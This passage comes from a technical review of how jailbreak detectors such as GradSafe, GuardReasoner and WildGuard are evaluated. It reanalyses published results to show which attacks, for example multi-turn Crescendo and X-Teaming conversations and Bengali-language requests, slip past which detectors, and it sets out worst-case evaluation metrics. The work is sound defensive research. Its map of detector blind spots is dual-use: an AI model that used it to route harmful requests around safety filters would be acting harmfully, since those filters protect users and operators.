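The attacks are the same in both columns, so the fall in AUC comes entirely from the harmless conversations. People ask chatbots about upsetting, technical and politically sensitive topics, and they write role-play. Many of these messages evidently produce gradients more like the unsafe reference than those from a polite exchange about cooking. An operator relying on the synthetic test would have expected to flag about one in eleven harmless conversations, but would have flagged ten in eleven.

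The way Sheta and colleagues chose the threshold probably contributed to this. They picked the value with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Attacks made up three quarters of the synthetic test, so even a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.85. Choosing a threshold by F1 on such a test does little to limit false positives. The resulting threshold was 0.0205, a twelfth of the 0.25 that Xie and colleagues used with Llama 2. It would have been better to choose the threshold using a false positive budget, but only with realistic conversations, since the MTK detector far exceeded its own budget on real users' prompts.

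The two sets also differ in conversation length, but this can't be the main cause of the higher false positive rate on WildChat. Most of the synthetic conversations have only two turns, and a longer conversation has more windows and so more chances of a high score. If each window had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, a conversation with two windows would have a 19% chance of a false alarm, and one with seven would have a 52% chance. But when Sheta and colleagues scored all the messages at once, so that each conversation had only one score, the false positive rate on WildChat was almost the same.

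Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates and were kept as part of real traffic. Some of the "false" positives may therefore be real attacks, and the true AUC may be somewhat higher than 0.76. But mislabelling could explain a 91% false positive rate only if most of the sample were jailbreaks.

### Does a longer conversation dilute the signature?

Sheta and colleagues found that, on Llama 3.1, a detector did not need context when an attacker spread a request over several messages, contrary to what one would expect. The table below gives their AUCs against WildChat, with two further tests in the last two columns.

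| Messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

Scoring each message separately worked best against the human attacks. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The gradient of a window's combined text reflects all of its messages, so each harmless message turns the gradient away from the unsafe reference. The effect is largest in long conversations, as expected if dilution is the cause. In conversations with at least seven user messages, the AUC was 0.86 with one message per window and 0.74 with all the messages together.

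Even the best setting, scoring single messages, is far from practical. It caught 51% of the human attacks at a false positive rate of 10% on WildChat. The AUC also differed between tactics. It was 0.90 for injected instructions and 0.76 for direct requests. The lower figure is some evidence against the view that GradSafe works best on plain questions, though a direct request within a multi-turn jailbreak may not be much like a stand-alone question.

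GradSafe did much worse on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates gradually. Sheta and colleagues ran the attack on 200 harmful objectives and confirmed 149 successes. When GradSafe scores single messages, it cannot distinguish these successful attacks from ordinary traffic (AUC 0.50). When it scores longer windows, it gives them lower scores than most harmless conversations. The other 51 runs broke off for a technical reason and left only the original harmful objective as text. Including them raises the single-message AUC to 0.59, because GradSafe recognises an openly harmful objective more easily.

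Dilution can't explain the AUC of 0.50, because a window of one message has no other messages to dilute the signal. At most, it explains the further fall to about 0.3. Sheta and colleagues point out that the messages in a successful Crescendo attack are formal and neutral, and that the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies, which their detector does not process. Real users' messages, however, can be emotional or provocative. The successful attacks also averaged about three user messages, while many WildChat conversations are longer. This difference may also have lowered the AUCs, although the AUC was just as low when each conversation had a single score.

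Xin and colleagues report the opposite result for the same attack. In their study, GradSafe caught 97% of Crescendo conversations aimed at GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Several differences between the two studies could have affected the result: Xin and colleagues included failed attempts, which were the majority, took the gradients from Llama 2 and used a fixed threshold. Their harmless examples were single requests, so they give no false positive rate for harmless conversations. Given the WildChat result, we can't assume that this rate was low.

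The Qwen2.5 column further limits the dilution explanation. Sheta and colleagues built a new unsafe reference for this model by the same procedure and tested the same conversations. No setting did much better than chance, and scoring all the messages together did best. If dilution were the main problem, single messages should have given a clear signal, as they did on Llama 3.1, but on Qwen2.5 there was hardly any signal to dilute. The low scores across all settings are stronger evidence than the reversed order, since the differences are small and the confidence intervals for one message and for all messages overlap. An operator can't assume that a signature found in one model exists in another, or that the threshold carries over. The synthetic threshold from Llama 3.1 flagged between 39% and 83% of harmless conversations on Qwen2.5, depending on the window.

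### Attempts to repair the signature

Sheta and colleagues tried three remedies, and none beat plain GradSafe with windows of three messages. The first corrected each score for the surrounding context, by subtraction or by taking a ratio. This lowered the AUC from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717, apparently because the correction removed part of the unsafe signal along with the harmless background.

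The second remedy was to estimate the directions typical of harmless conversations and remove them from the gradient. In a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations, the AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.704. Harmless conversations and attacks seem to share some of the directions that GradSafe relies on. If so, the harmless directions can't be removed without also removing some of the signal GradSafe uses to detect attacks.

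For the third, they built the unsafe reference from multi-turn examples instead of single prompts. The AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.781 for the original reference, but the pilot had only 20 conversations of each kind, far too few to tell these values apart. This most obvious version of the idea brought no large improvement, but a reference built from many varied conversations might still help.

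Sheta and colleagues limit their claims. Each result depends on one version of the signature and one collection of harmless conversations, and they don't claim that Qwen2.5 is inherently harder to protect. They measured how well the scores separate attacks from harmless conversations but did not test a complete blocking system. They also make no claim about an adaptive attacker who works directly against the gradient score. The Crescendo attacks that GradSafe failed to separate from ordinary traffic were not optimised against it.

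## How is the minimum over attacks calculated?

Perplexity filters and GradSafe both catch nearly every prompt from some attacks and almost none from others. To rank such detectors, testers have to combine the per-attack results into one figure. They can use the average or one of two kinds of minimum. The two minimums can differ greatly on the same test.

### Three figures from one table

Suppose a tester has *m* harmful requests and *n* attacks, and applies every attack to every request. The detector scores each of the *m* × *n* resulting prompts. The tester compares all the scores with a single threshold, which they chose beforehand using harmless prompts to keep the false positive rate within a limit such as 1%.

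Write *F*ᵢⱼ = 1 if the detector flags request *i* under attack *j*, and *F*ᵢⱼ = 0 if the prompt gets through. The detection rate for attack *j* is

*d*ⱼ = (1/*m*) × Σ *F*ᵢⱼ, summed over the requests *i*.

The three figures are then:

average detection rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *d*ⱼ, summed over the attacks *j*

worst-attack detection rate = the smallest of *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ

per-request worst case = (1/*m*) × Σ minⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ, summed over the requests *i*

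The minimum in the last line is 1 only if the detector flags request *i* under every attack, so the per-request worst case is the share of requests for which no tested attack gets past the detector. It takes the minimum over attacks before averaging over requests, whereas the worst-attack rate averages first.

The worst-attack rate avoids the problem of choosing weights. Call it *W*. For any weights that add up to 1, none of them negative,

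*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ ≥ *w*₁*W* + *w*₂*W* + … + *w*ₙ*W* = *W*,

because no detection rate is below *W*. Putting all the weight on the weakest attack gives exactly *W*, so *W* is the lowest average that any mix of the tested attacks can produce. This assumes the same mix for every request. If attackers can choose a different attack for each request, the same argument applies to each row of the table, and the lowest possible average is the per-request worst case.

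The per-request worst case can't exceed the worst-attack rate, since a request that the detector flags under every attack is also one that it flags under the weakest. There is a lower limit as well. Attack *j* gets a share 1 − *d*ⱼ of the requests past the detector, and the total share missed is largest when no two attacks succeed on the same request. Therefore

1 − Σ (1 − *d*ⱼ) ≤ per-request worst case ≤ *W* ≤ average detection rate,

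with 0 as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative.

### How much the overlap matters

Suppose three attacks are each applied to the same 100 requests, and a detector catches 95, 90 and 80 of the resulting prompts. The average detection rate is 88.3% and the worst-attack rate is 80%. The per-request worst case depends on whether the 5, 10 and 20 misses fall on the same requests.

| Overlap of the misses | Requests missed under at least one attack | Per-request worst case |
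|---|---|---|
| Nested: each attack's misses include those of the attacks with fewer | 20 | 80% |
| Statistically independent | about 32 | about 68% |
| No shared misses | 35 | 65% |

The three detection rates alone show that the per-request worst case is between 65% and 80%. With more attacks, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. For example, if a detector catches 90% of requests under each of twelve attacks, the per-request worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

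In the extreme case, *n* attacks each defeat the detector on a different 1/*n* of the requests. With 100 requests and 100 attacks, the detector catches 99% of requests under each attack, so the average and the worst-attack rate are both 99%. But every request gets through under one attack, so the per-request worst-case rate is 0%. As *n* grows, the worst-attack rate approaches 100% while the per-request worst-case rate stays at 0%. A small gap between the average and the worst-attack rate is therefore no evidence that the per-request worst-case rate is high.

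The worst-attack rate describes the risk from an attacker who uses one attack for every request, such as someone who has copied a single template. The per-request worst case describes the risk from an attacker who wants one particular answer and keeps trying different attacks to get it. The per-request figure can only stay the same or fall as testers add attacks. If a detector catches 98% of the requests made with each attack and the misses are independent, the figure is about 67% with 20 attacks and 36% with 50. Two per-request figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

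### One threshold for every attack

A tester has to use one threshold for all the attacks, because an operator has to set the threshold before a prompt arrives and prompts aren't labelled with the attack that produced them. The table shows a hypothetical detector at two settings.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate, attack A | Detection rate, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 95% | 40% |
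| 0.3 | 20% | 99% | 95% |

With a false positive limit of 1%, the threshold has to be 0.8, and the lowest detection rate across attacks is 40%. A tester who used 0.8 for attack A and 0.3 for attack B would get a minimum of 95%, and might report it alongside the 1% false positive rate measured at 0.8. No operator could reproduce that result, because a detector that applied both thresholds to every prompt would flag everything scoring above 0.3, including 20% of harmless prompts.

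A tester can use different thresholds for different attacks without noticing. On a fixed set of harmless prompts, the false positive rate depends only on the threshold, so setting one limit on that rate gives the same threshold for every attack. The F1 score also depends on the attack prompts, so a tester who picks the threshold with the best F1 for each attack will probably get several thresholds. This can also happen when a tester pairs each attack with its own set of harmless prompts.

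A detector can legitimately use different thresholds for inputs that the operator can tell apart, such as prompts in different languages. The rule that assigns the thresholds is then part of the detector, so the tester should apply it to every prompt and measure one overall false positive rate.

Comparisons between detectors also need a common limit on the false positive rate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false positive rates of 1.6% for its own detector, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. If Llama Guard 4 catches fewer attacks at these settings, that may be partly because it flags so little overall. When a detector gives a score, the tester can adjust its threshold to meet the common limit. If it gives only a yes or no, the tester can at least report its false positive rate beside the minimum.

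### Attack bundling and its successors

The per-request minimum has a longer history in image classification. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Papers on defences used to list the classifier's error rate under each attack, much as papers on jailbreak detectors do now.

In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) objected to using such lists as evidence that a defence is strong. In his invented example, the error rates under three attacks are 3%, 11% and 99%. The defence has failed despite the two low rates, because attackers will choose the third attack. Reporting the highest error rate is better and is enough to show that a defence is broken, but Goodfellow used the extreme case above to argue that it still can't show that a defence works.

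Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, runs every attack on every image, counts an error if any attack succeeds, and then averages over the images. If there are two images and each of two attacks fools the classifier on a different one, each attack has an error rate of 50%, but the bundle has an error rate of 100%. Choosing the strongest attack for each case was already common in computer security, so Goodfellow did not claim the principle as new. He named it, worked out how inaccurate the older method could be, and added the procedure to CleverHans, a software library for testing classifiers.

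Bundling assumes the attacker can try many attacks and see which one works. Goodfellow notes that a service might ban accounts that appear to do this. In the extreme case where only one of 100 attacks works, an attacker who tries them in random order needs about 50 attempts on average. If the operator suspends the account at the third flag, the attacker has only a 3% chance of success per account. The per-request worst case leaves out bans, so it can be too pessimistic about a whole service. But bans offer little protection when the detector is openly available, because an attacker with a copy of the system can test every attack privately and submit only the one that works.

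*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends taking the minimum over attacks for each example, then averaging over examples. This also allows a comparison between two defences when each does better against a different attack. The paper acknowledges that the result for the worst single attack is often very close to this figure. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, it suggests plotting results over a range of thresholds.

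In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) used the per-example minimum to compare ways of training classifiers. They tested each classifier with several attacks for each of three types of image alteration. The table shows the share of handwritten digits that two of their models still classified correctly. The averages are calculated from their results.

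| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Lowest | All attacks, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the most damaging alteration of each image | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| On all three alterations of each image | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% | 39.2% | 34.9% |

The two averages are almost equal, but the first model did better on both minimums. Its per-image figure is nearly nine percentage points below its result for the worst type.

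*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which made the minimum a standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if at least one succeeds. For one defence whose designers had reported 58.6% accuracy under attack, the four attacks left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and the combined accuracy was 29.35%. Most of the fall from the reported accuracy came from the choice of attacks, and taking the minimum for each image lowered it by less than two further points.

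That small final step was typical. Of the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results, only five had a per-image figure more than one point below the result for the strongest single attack, and the largest gap was 2.2 points. The strongest attack succeeded on nearly all the images where the weaker ones did, probably because all four attacks search for small changes to the same image, and an image that one of them can get misclassified is often vulnerable to the others.

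In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) record the smallest alteration to each image with which any attack in a pool fools the classifier, rather than just whether an attack succeeds. They use these values to calculate accuracy for alterations of every size. Since running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, they select smaller sets of attacks that stay within a fixed number of queries. They tested these sets on 13 defences not used in the selection. Their largest set came at least as close to the full pool's results as AutoAttack did on 13, 12 or 10 of the defences, depending on how they measured the size of an alteration.

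They also found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the size of alteration a tester allows. Under one measure, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places as the size changed. The threshold could have a similar effect on detectors, so the best detector at a 5% false positive limit may not be the best at 1%. The per-request worst case at any threshold is the share of requests whose lowest score over all the attacks exceeds that threshold, so a tester only needs each request's lowest score to calculate it.

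### The ensemble attack success rate

Jailbreak researchers use the same calculation to measure attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, give the formula for the "ensemble" attack success rate, which counts a request as jailbroken if any of several attack variants succeeds. Write *S*ᵢⱼ = 1 if request *i* under attack *j* gets past the detector and draws a harmful answer. Then

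ensemble attack success rate = (1/*m*) × Σ maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ, summed over the requests *i*.

An attack can succeed only if the detector misses it, so this rate is at most 1 minus the per-request worst case, and it may be much lower. Suppose attack A gets a request past the detector but the model refuses it, while attack B would make the model comply but the detector flags it. Neither attack succeeds, even though the detector misses A.

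*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests filters for AI systems that act in physical settings, measures both how often an unsafe instruction passes the filter and how often a hazard follows. To calculate the ensemble rate, a tester needs both outcomes for each prompt. Multiplying the detector's overall miss rate by the model's overall compliance rate gives the wrong answer if the model is more or less likely to comply with prompts that the detector misses than with other prompts.

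In jailbreak tests, the two minimums can differ much more than they did for AutoAttack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine settings of PAIR, a model-written attack, and 36 settings of an attack that encodes the request. They used 100 harmful requests and no detector. The table below shows the share of requests that the model withstood, calculated from the attacks' success rates, with each setting counted as a separate attack.

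| Attack and target model | Average over settings | Worst single setting | Every setting, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 31% | 12% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.4% | 25% | 7% |
| Encoded requests, Mistral-7B | 84.1% | 19% | 0% |
| Encoded requests, Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 48% | 15% |
| Encoded requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 83% | 57% |

The per-request figure is between 18 and 33 points below the result for the worst setting because different settings succeed on partly different requests. In its shortest runs on Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests with three different prompt templates, and on 48% with at least one of them. That combined rate would have been 24% if the best template's successes had included all the others', 60% if no successes had overlapped, and 49% if they had been independent, so the templates behaved almost independently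 in these runs.

Some of this apparent variety may come from chance. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating a single attack would make it succeed on more requests. Luo and Han tested this by sending harmful requests without any attack. Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 58% of them within five tries and to 98% within 80, while GPT-4o rose only from 7% to 11%. To keep comparisons fair, Luo and Han allow a fixed number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so a group with more variants repeats each one fewer times.

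How answers are judged matters even more when a single success is enough, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false verdict. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed in 100% of cases when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but in 50% with a stricter judge. Even without a judge, a detector's per-request worst case depends on the number of attempts whenever the attack or the detector involves chance.

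### The procedure and the records it needs

The whole calculation fits in a few lines:

```
given: a detector, harmless prompts H, m requests, n attacks,
       and a false positive limit b

t = lowest threshold at which the detector flags
    at most a share b of H
keep t fixed from here on

for each request i:
    for each attack j:
        prompt  = attack j applied to request i
        s[i, j] = detector's score for prompt
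        F[i, j] = 1 if s[i, j] > t, otherwise 0

for each attack j:
    d[j] = mean of F[i, j] over all requests i

average      = mean of d[j] over all attacks j
worst_attack = minimum of d[j] over all attacks j
per_request  = mean over all requests i of
               (minimum of F[i, j] over all attacks j)
```

The tester should then measure the false positive rate again on harmless prompts outside H.

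The table *F* must have no gaps. Suppose attack A runs on all 100 requests and the detector catches every prompt, while attack B runs on only 50 and gets ten past the detector. The worst-attack rate is 80%, but the per-request figure is 90%, because 90 of the 100 requests have no recorded miss. In a complete table, the per-request figure can't exceed the worst-attack rate. Tests that take each attack's prompts from a different source, with different requests, can give a worst-attack rate but not a per-request worst case.

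If an attack produces several prompts for one request, the tester has to decide beforehand how many to use and what counts as detection. For an attacker who can send them all, *F*ᵢⱼ should be 1 only if the detector flags every one. Detectors that work partly at random, such as SmoothLLM, need repeated runs. Croce and Hein ran randomised classifiers five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average. A tester can do the same by setting *F*ᵢⱼ to the share of runs in which the detector flags the prompt. The result applies to an attacker who sends the prompt once, and an attacker who can resend it will do better.

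When a pipeline has several filters, the tester needs to combine their results for each prompt before taking the minimum over attacks. Suppose the input filter catches all of attack A and none of attack B, and the output filter does the reverse. Each filter has a worst-attack rate of 0%, but together they catch every prompt from both attacks. *GuardrailAgent* tracks the combined result by measuring how many jailbreaks pass its input check and how many of those its output check then catches.

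The records to keep for each prompt are:

- an identifier for the request, and the attack with its settings;
- the attempt number and any random seed;
- the detector's score and whether it flagged the prompt;
- if the tester also ran the model, whether the answer was harmful and which judge decided this.

The threshold, the harmless prompts used to set it and the measured false positive rate belong with the results. If a paper publishes only a detection rate for each attack, readers can't calculate the worst case for each request, a problem that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also point out for attack success rates. For 100 requests and twelve attacks, the full table has only 1,200 scores, and researchers can publish it without releasing any jailbreak prompts by identifying requests and attacks by number.

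## What do published results look like when the minimum replaces the average?

Wang and colleagues presented a comparison of jailbreak detectors at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind various detectors and ranked the detectors by averages over the attacks. They also published a pass rate for each attack, which makes it possible to find the minimums. The minimums below are new calculations from their figures, as are the other combined figures unless credited to a paper.

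The detector GuardReasoner is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it classifies a prompt. WildGuard is an openly available moderation model. SelfDefend has a second language model check the prompt while the protected model processes it. One version looks for harmful passages and the other looks for the user's intent.

The table shows detection rates for five detectors that decide before the user gets a response. The last column gives the attack success rate with no detector.

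| Attack | Gradient Cuff | GuardReasoner | WildGuard | PromptGuard | GradSafe | Success, no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts (IJP) | 94% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 40% | 8% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 86% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 23% | 13% |
| Optimised but readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 98% | 99% | 98% | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| Model-written prompts (TAP) | 91% | 93% | 94% | 6% | 42% | 13% |
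| Model-written variations (LLM-Fuzzer) | 52% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 42% | 49% |
| Requests split into parts (DrAttack) | 87% | 64% | 50% | 6% | 58% | 10% |
| Requests in Bengali (MultiJail) | 85% | 65% | 20% | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| Fixed conversations (ActorAttack) | 35% | 26% | 24% | 0.5% | 14% | 23% |
| Adaptive conversations (X-Teaming) | 29% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 91% |

X-Teaming is the strongest attack on the undefended model and the one these detectors catch least often, although PromptGuard does equally badly on the Bengali requests. The next table therefore gives each detector's average and worst-attack rates with and without X-Teaming.

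| Detector | Average, nine attacks | Worst of nine | Average without X-Teaming | Worst without X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 73% | 29% | 79% | 35% |
| GuardReasoner | 72% | 4% | 81% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 65% | 2% | 73% | 20% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 64% | 3% | 72% | 23% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 58% | 1% | 65% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 40% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 36% | 1% | 40% | 8% |
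| Llama Guard, original version | 30% | 0% | 33% | 3% |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner have almost the same average, but Gradient Cuff's worst-attack rate is seven times as high. Small differences between the lowest rates mean little. The X-Teaming rates are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 conversations, so GuardReasoner's 4% and WildGuard's 2% probably differ by only two conversations.

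Dropping X-Teaming raises GuardReasoner's average detection rate by nine points and its minimum by 22. GuardReasoner then beats Gradient Cuff on the average but not the minimum. Dropping the second multi-turn attack as well puts GuardReasoner ahead on both, with an average of 88% and a minimum of 64%, compared with 85% and 52% for Gradient Cuff. PromptGuard's minimum stays at zero because it misses every Bengali request.

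Leaving out the multi-turn attacks makes sense for a service that accepts a single prompt and keeps no conversation history, since nobody can use those attacks there. For a chatbot, leaving them out would hide the weakness that the minimum is meant to expose.

Gradient Cuff's lead needs qualifying because Wang and colleagues did not hold the detectors to a common false positive limit. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, Gradient Cuff had the highest false positive rate, at 8.3%. A stricter threshold would probably lower its detection rates, including the 29%.

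Second, Gradient Cuff flags any prompt that the protected model mostly refuses in its test samples, so its score partly reflects the model's own safety training. This probably explains part of its result here, because Llama 3 resists most of these attacks without a detector. Gradient Cuff's detection rate is much lower on LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, the two attacks that work best on the undefended model. It could do considerably worse with a more compliant model.

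The comparison between detectors is also inexact, because TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming revise their prompts as they go and so sent each detector different ones. The hand-written prompts, Bengali requests and ActorAttack conversations were the same for all detectors.

Wang and colleagues' overall leaderboard hides weak spots even more than the average detection rate does. It averages five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: mean attack success, mean pass rate, delay, memory use and false positive rate. PromptGuard ranks first of 13 entries, and GuardReasoner's prompt-side version ranks last, largely because it is slow and uses a lot of memory. Even the perplexity filter, which caught nothing from eight of the nine attacks, ranks above GuardReasoner's prompt-side version. Wang and colleagues do warn that PromptGuard's pass rate suggests gaps and that the best choice depends on the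 deployment.

*SelfGrader* (2026) uses the same sources of attack prompts as Wang and colleagues and two of the same sets of harmless prompts. It adds harmless mathematics and programming problems, and tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct along with three other models. The choice of attacks in Wang and colleagues' table therefore affects later rankings too.

### Why response-side pass rates look so good

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that examine the model's answer. These versions have average pass rates of 22.5%, 15.8% and 14.1%, which would correspond to detection rates of 78%, 84% and 86%, all higher than Gradient Cuff's.

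However, the figures for the response-side versions measure something different from a prompt-side detector's pass rate. Their published pass rate equals the attack success rate on every attack, so an attack that the model refuses apparently doesn't count as a pass, even if the detector did nothing. For a prompt-side detector, the same attack counts as a pass if the detector lets it through, whatever the model then does.

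The response-side counting method would give a model with no detector an average "detection rate" of 76%, because the attacks succeed against it only 23.7% of the time. That is higher than the rate for any prompt-side detector in the table. Llama Guard's response-side version scores little more than one point higher.

A fairer measure for a response-side detector is the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops. WildGuard's response-side version reduced LLM-Fuzzer's success rate from 49% to 9%, or by about four fifths, and ActorAttack's from 22.7% to 14.8%, or by about a third. Against X-Teaming, all three response-side detectors left success rates of 95% or 96%, slightly above the 91% without a detector. This increase is probably due to variation between runs, since X-Teaming writes new conversations each time.

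### Five attacks on the same 100 requests

The nine attacks don't all use the same harmful requests, so the full table can't give a per-request worst case. But GCG, AutoDAN, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and DrAttack all start from the same 100 requests, so it is possible to calculate limits on the per-request worst case across these five.

GuardReasoner missed 0, 1, 7, 2 and 36 of the 100 requests under the five attacks respectively, so its average detection rate is 90.8% and its worst-attack rate is 64%. The per-request worst case, meaning the share of requests detected under every attack, is also 64% if the 36 requests missed under DrAttack include all those missed under the other attacks. If no request was missed under more than one attack, GuardReasoner missed 46 different requests and the figure is 54%.

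| Detector | Average | Worst attack | Per-request worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 90.8% | 64% | between 54% and 64% |
| WildGuard | 88.0% | 50% | between 40% and 50% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 87.2% | 82% | between 36% and 82% |
| Gradient Cuff | 82.8% | 52% | between 14% and 52% |

GuardReasoner has the highest average of the four detectors, but SelfDefend beats it by 18 points when each is scored on its worst attack, because SelfDefend's misses are spread fairly evenly across attacks. Either detector could lead on the share of requests caught under every attack. If misses were independent between attacks, that share would be about 58% for GuardReasoner and about 50% for SelfDefend, which would put GuardReasoner ahead again.

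Nearly all of GuardReasoner's misses come from one attack, so the overlap can have little effect on the result and the range is narrow. For SelfDefend, the overlap could change the result by 46 points. Calculating the exact figure would require the detector's verdict on each of the 500 prompts.

### When a missed attack rarely works

PromptGuard caught none of the Bengali requests, but only 4.4% of them got a harmful answer, the same share as with no detector. The worst attack for the detector can therefore differ from the worst attack for the whole system, as the next table shows for the eight attacks other than X-Teaming.

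| Detector | Lowest detection rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 35% (ActorAttack) | 36% (LLM-Fuzzer) |
| GuardReasoner | 26% (ActorAttack) | 14% (ActorAttack) |
| WildGuard | 20% (MultiJail) | 15% (ActorAttack) |
| PromptGuard | 0% (MultiJail) | 23% (ActorAttack) |
| GradSafe | 8% (MultiJail) | 45% (LLM-Fuzzer) |

Gradient Cuff has the best minimum detection rate of the five but the second-worst maximum attack success rate. It let through 48% of LLM-Fuzzer prompts, and three quarters of those drew a harmful answer. GuardReasoner let through 74% of ActorAttack conversations, and about a fifth of those succeeded. PromptGuard has a minimum detection rate of zero, but its maximum attack success rate is still lower than Gradient Cuff's.

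The right-hand column is more useful to an operator who will keep using this version of Llama 3, while the left-hand column is more useful to one who may change the model. The choice of column matters less when X-Teaming is included, because that attack succeeds in 64% of cases behind Gradient Cuff and in at least 91% behind the other four.

The maximum success rate is also sensitive to single odd results. SmoothLLM, which judges the model's answers to altered copies of a prompt, has the highest average attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' table, at 30.3%, which is worse than having no detector. They suggest that its random changes mainly help against optimised suffixes, which could explain why it doesn't reduce the success of other attacks but hardly why it would increase it. Most of the excess comes from ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% without a detector to 89.3%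 with SmoothLLM. Without that attack, SmoothLLM's average is 23.0%, slightly better than the 23.8% for the undefended model. The ActorAttack test should be repeated before anyone concludes that SmoothLLM is harmful.

### What a second set of runs changes

*HE-Guardrail* repeats six of the nine attacks on the same model in new runs, which use encrypted text, a newer Llama Guard and a different judge. Encryption seems to have had little effect on the detectors, whose decisions matched those of the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases.

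The prompts are not a new sample, though. GradSafe's pass rates exactly match those of Wang and colleagues on four of the six attacks, including 59.9% on 1,000 hand-written prompts, and two independent samples would be unlikely to agree so closely. The runs therefore test the implementation more than the choice of prompts.

| Detector, six shared attacks | Source of the runs | Average | Worst attack |
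|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original version | Wang and colleagues | 30% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | *HE-Guardrail* | 61% | 1.5% |
| GradSafe | Wang and colleagues | 40% | 8.3% |
| GradSafe | *HE-Guardrail* | 38% | 0.2% |
| JBShield | *HE-Guardrail* | 23% | 0.8% |

The newer Llama Guard's average detection rate is twice the original's, but its minimum is no higher. It does much better on all five single-turn attacks and catches at least 61% of each. However, it flagged only nine of the 600 ActorAttack conversations, while the original flagged about 20. The upgrade is a large improvement for a service without multi-turn conversations, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who can hold one.

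GradSafe's two rows show how much the minimum can depend on one cell. The averages differ by about two points, but the worst-attack rate falls from 8.3% to 0.2%, and the worst attack changes from the Bengali requests to ActorAttack. The ActorAttack conversations are a fixed, published set, so the attack itself probably didn't cause the difference. Perhaps the two studies passed the conversations to GradSafe differently. An operator would conclude from either rate that GradSafe is nearly useless against its worst attack.

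Attack success varies more with how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer and counted only the highest score as a success. Without a detector, they found that the Bengali requests succeeded in 4.4% of cases. *HE-Guardrail* used a classifier to judge answers of at most 200 tokens and reported 9.5%. For ActorAttack, Wang and colleagues reported the higher rate, 22.7% compared with 16.3% in *HE-Guardrail*.

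### Flagging on any detector's alarm

Different detectors miss different attacks, which suggests running several and flagging a prompt if any of them does. Wang and colleagues' results support this for the seven single-turn attacks. Each has at least one prompt-side detector that catches 85% or more of it. For the two kinds of conversation, the best rates are only 35% and 29%, both from Gradient Cuff.

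The combined detector catches at least as much of an attack as its best member does, and at most the sum of what its members catch. The same limits apply to harmless prompts. If the members have false positive rates *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₖ, then

largest of the *f*ᵢ ≤ combined false positive rate ≤ *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ.

The lower limit applies when the worst detector also flags every harmless prompt that the others flag, and the upper limit applies when no two detectors flag the same harmless prompt.

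Wang and colleagues give few exact false positive rates in their text, but the scores behind their leaderboard make it possible to recover most of the others. The scores come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. A score of 0 stands for the highest rate, 22.1% for the direct version of SelfDefend, and a score of 1 stands for the lowest, which belongs to the perplexity filter. Write *L* for that lowest rate. A detector with score *s* then has a false positive rate of

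(1 − *s*) × 22.1% + *s* × *L*.

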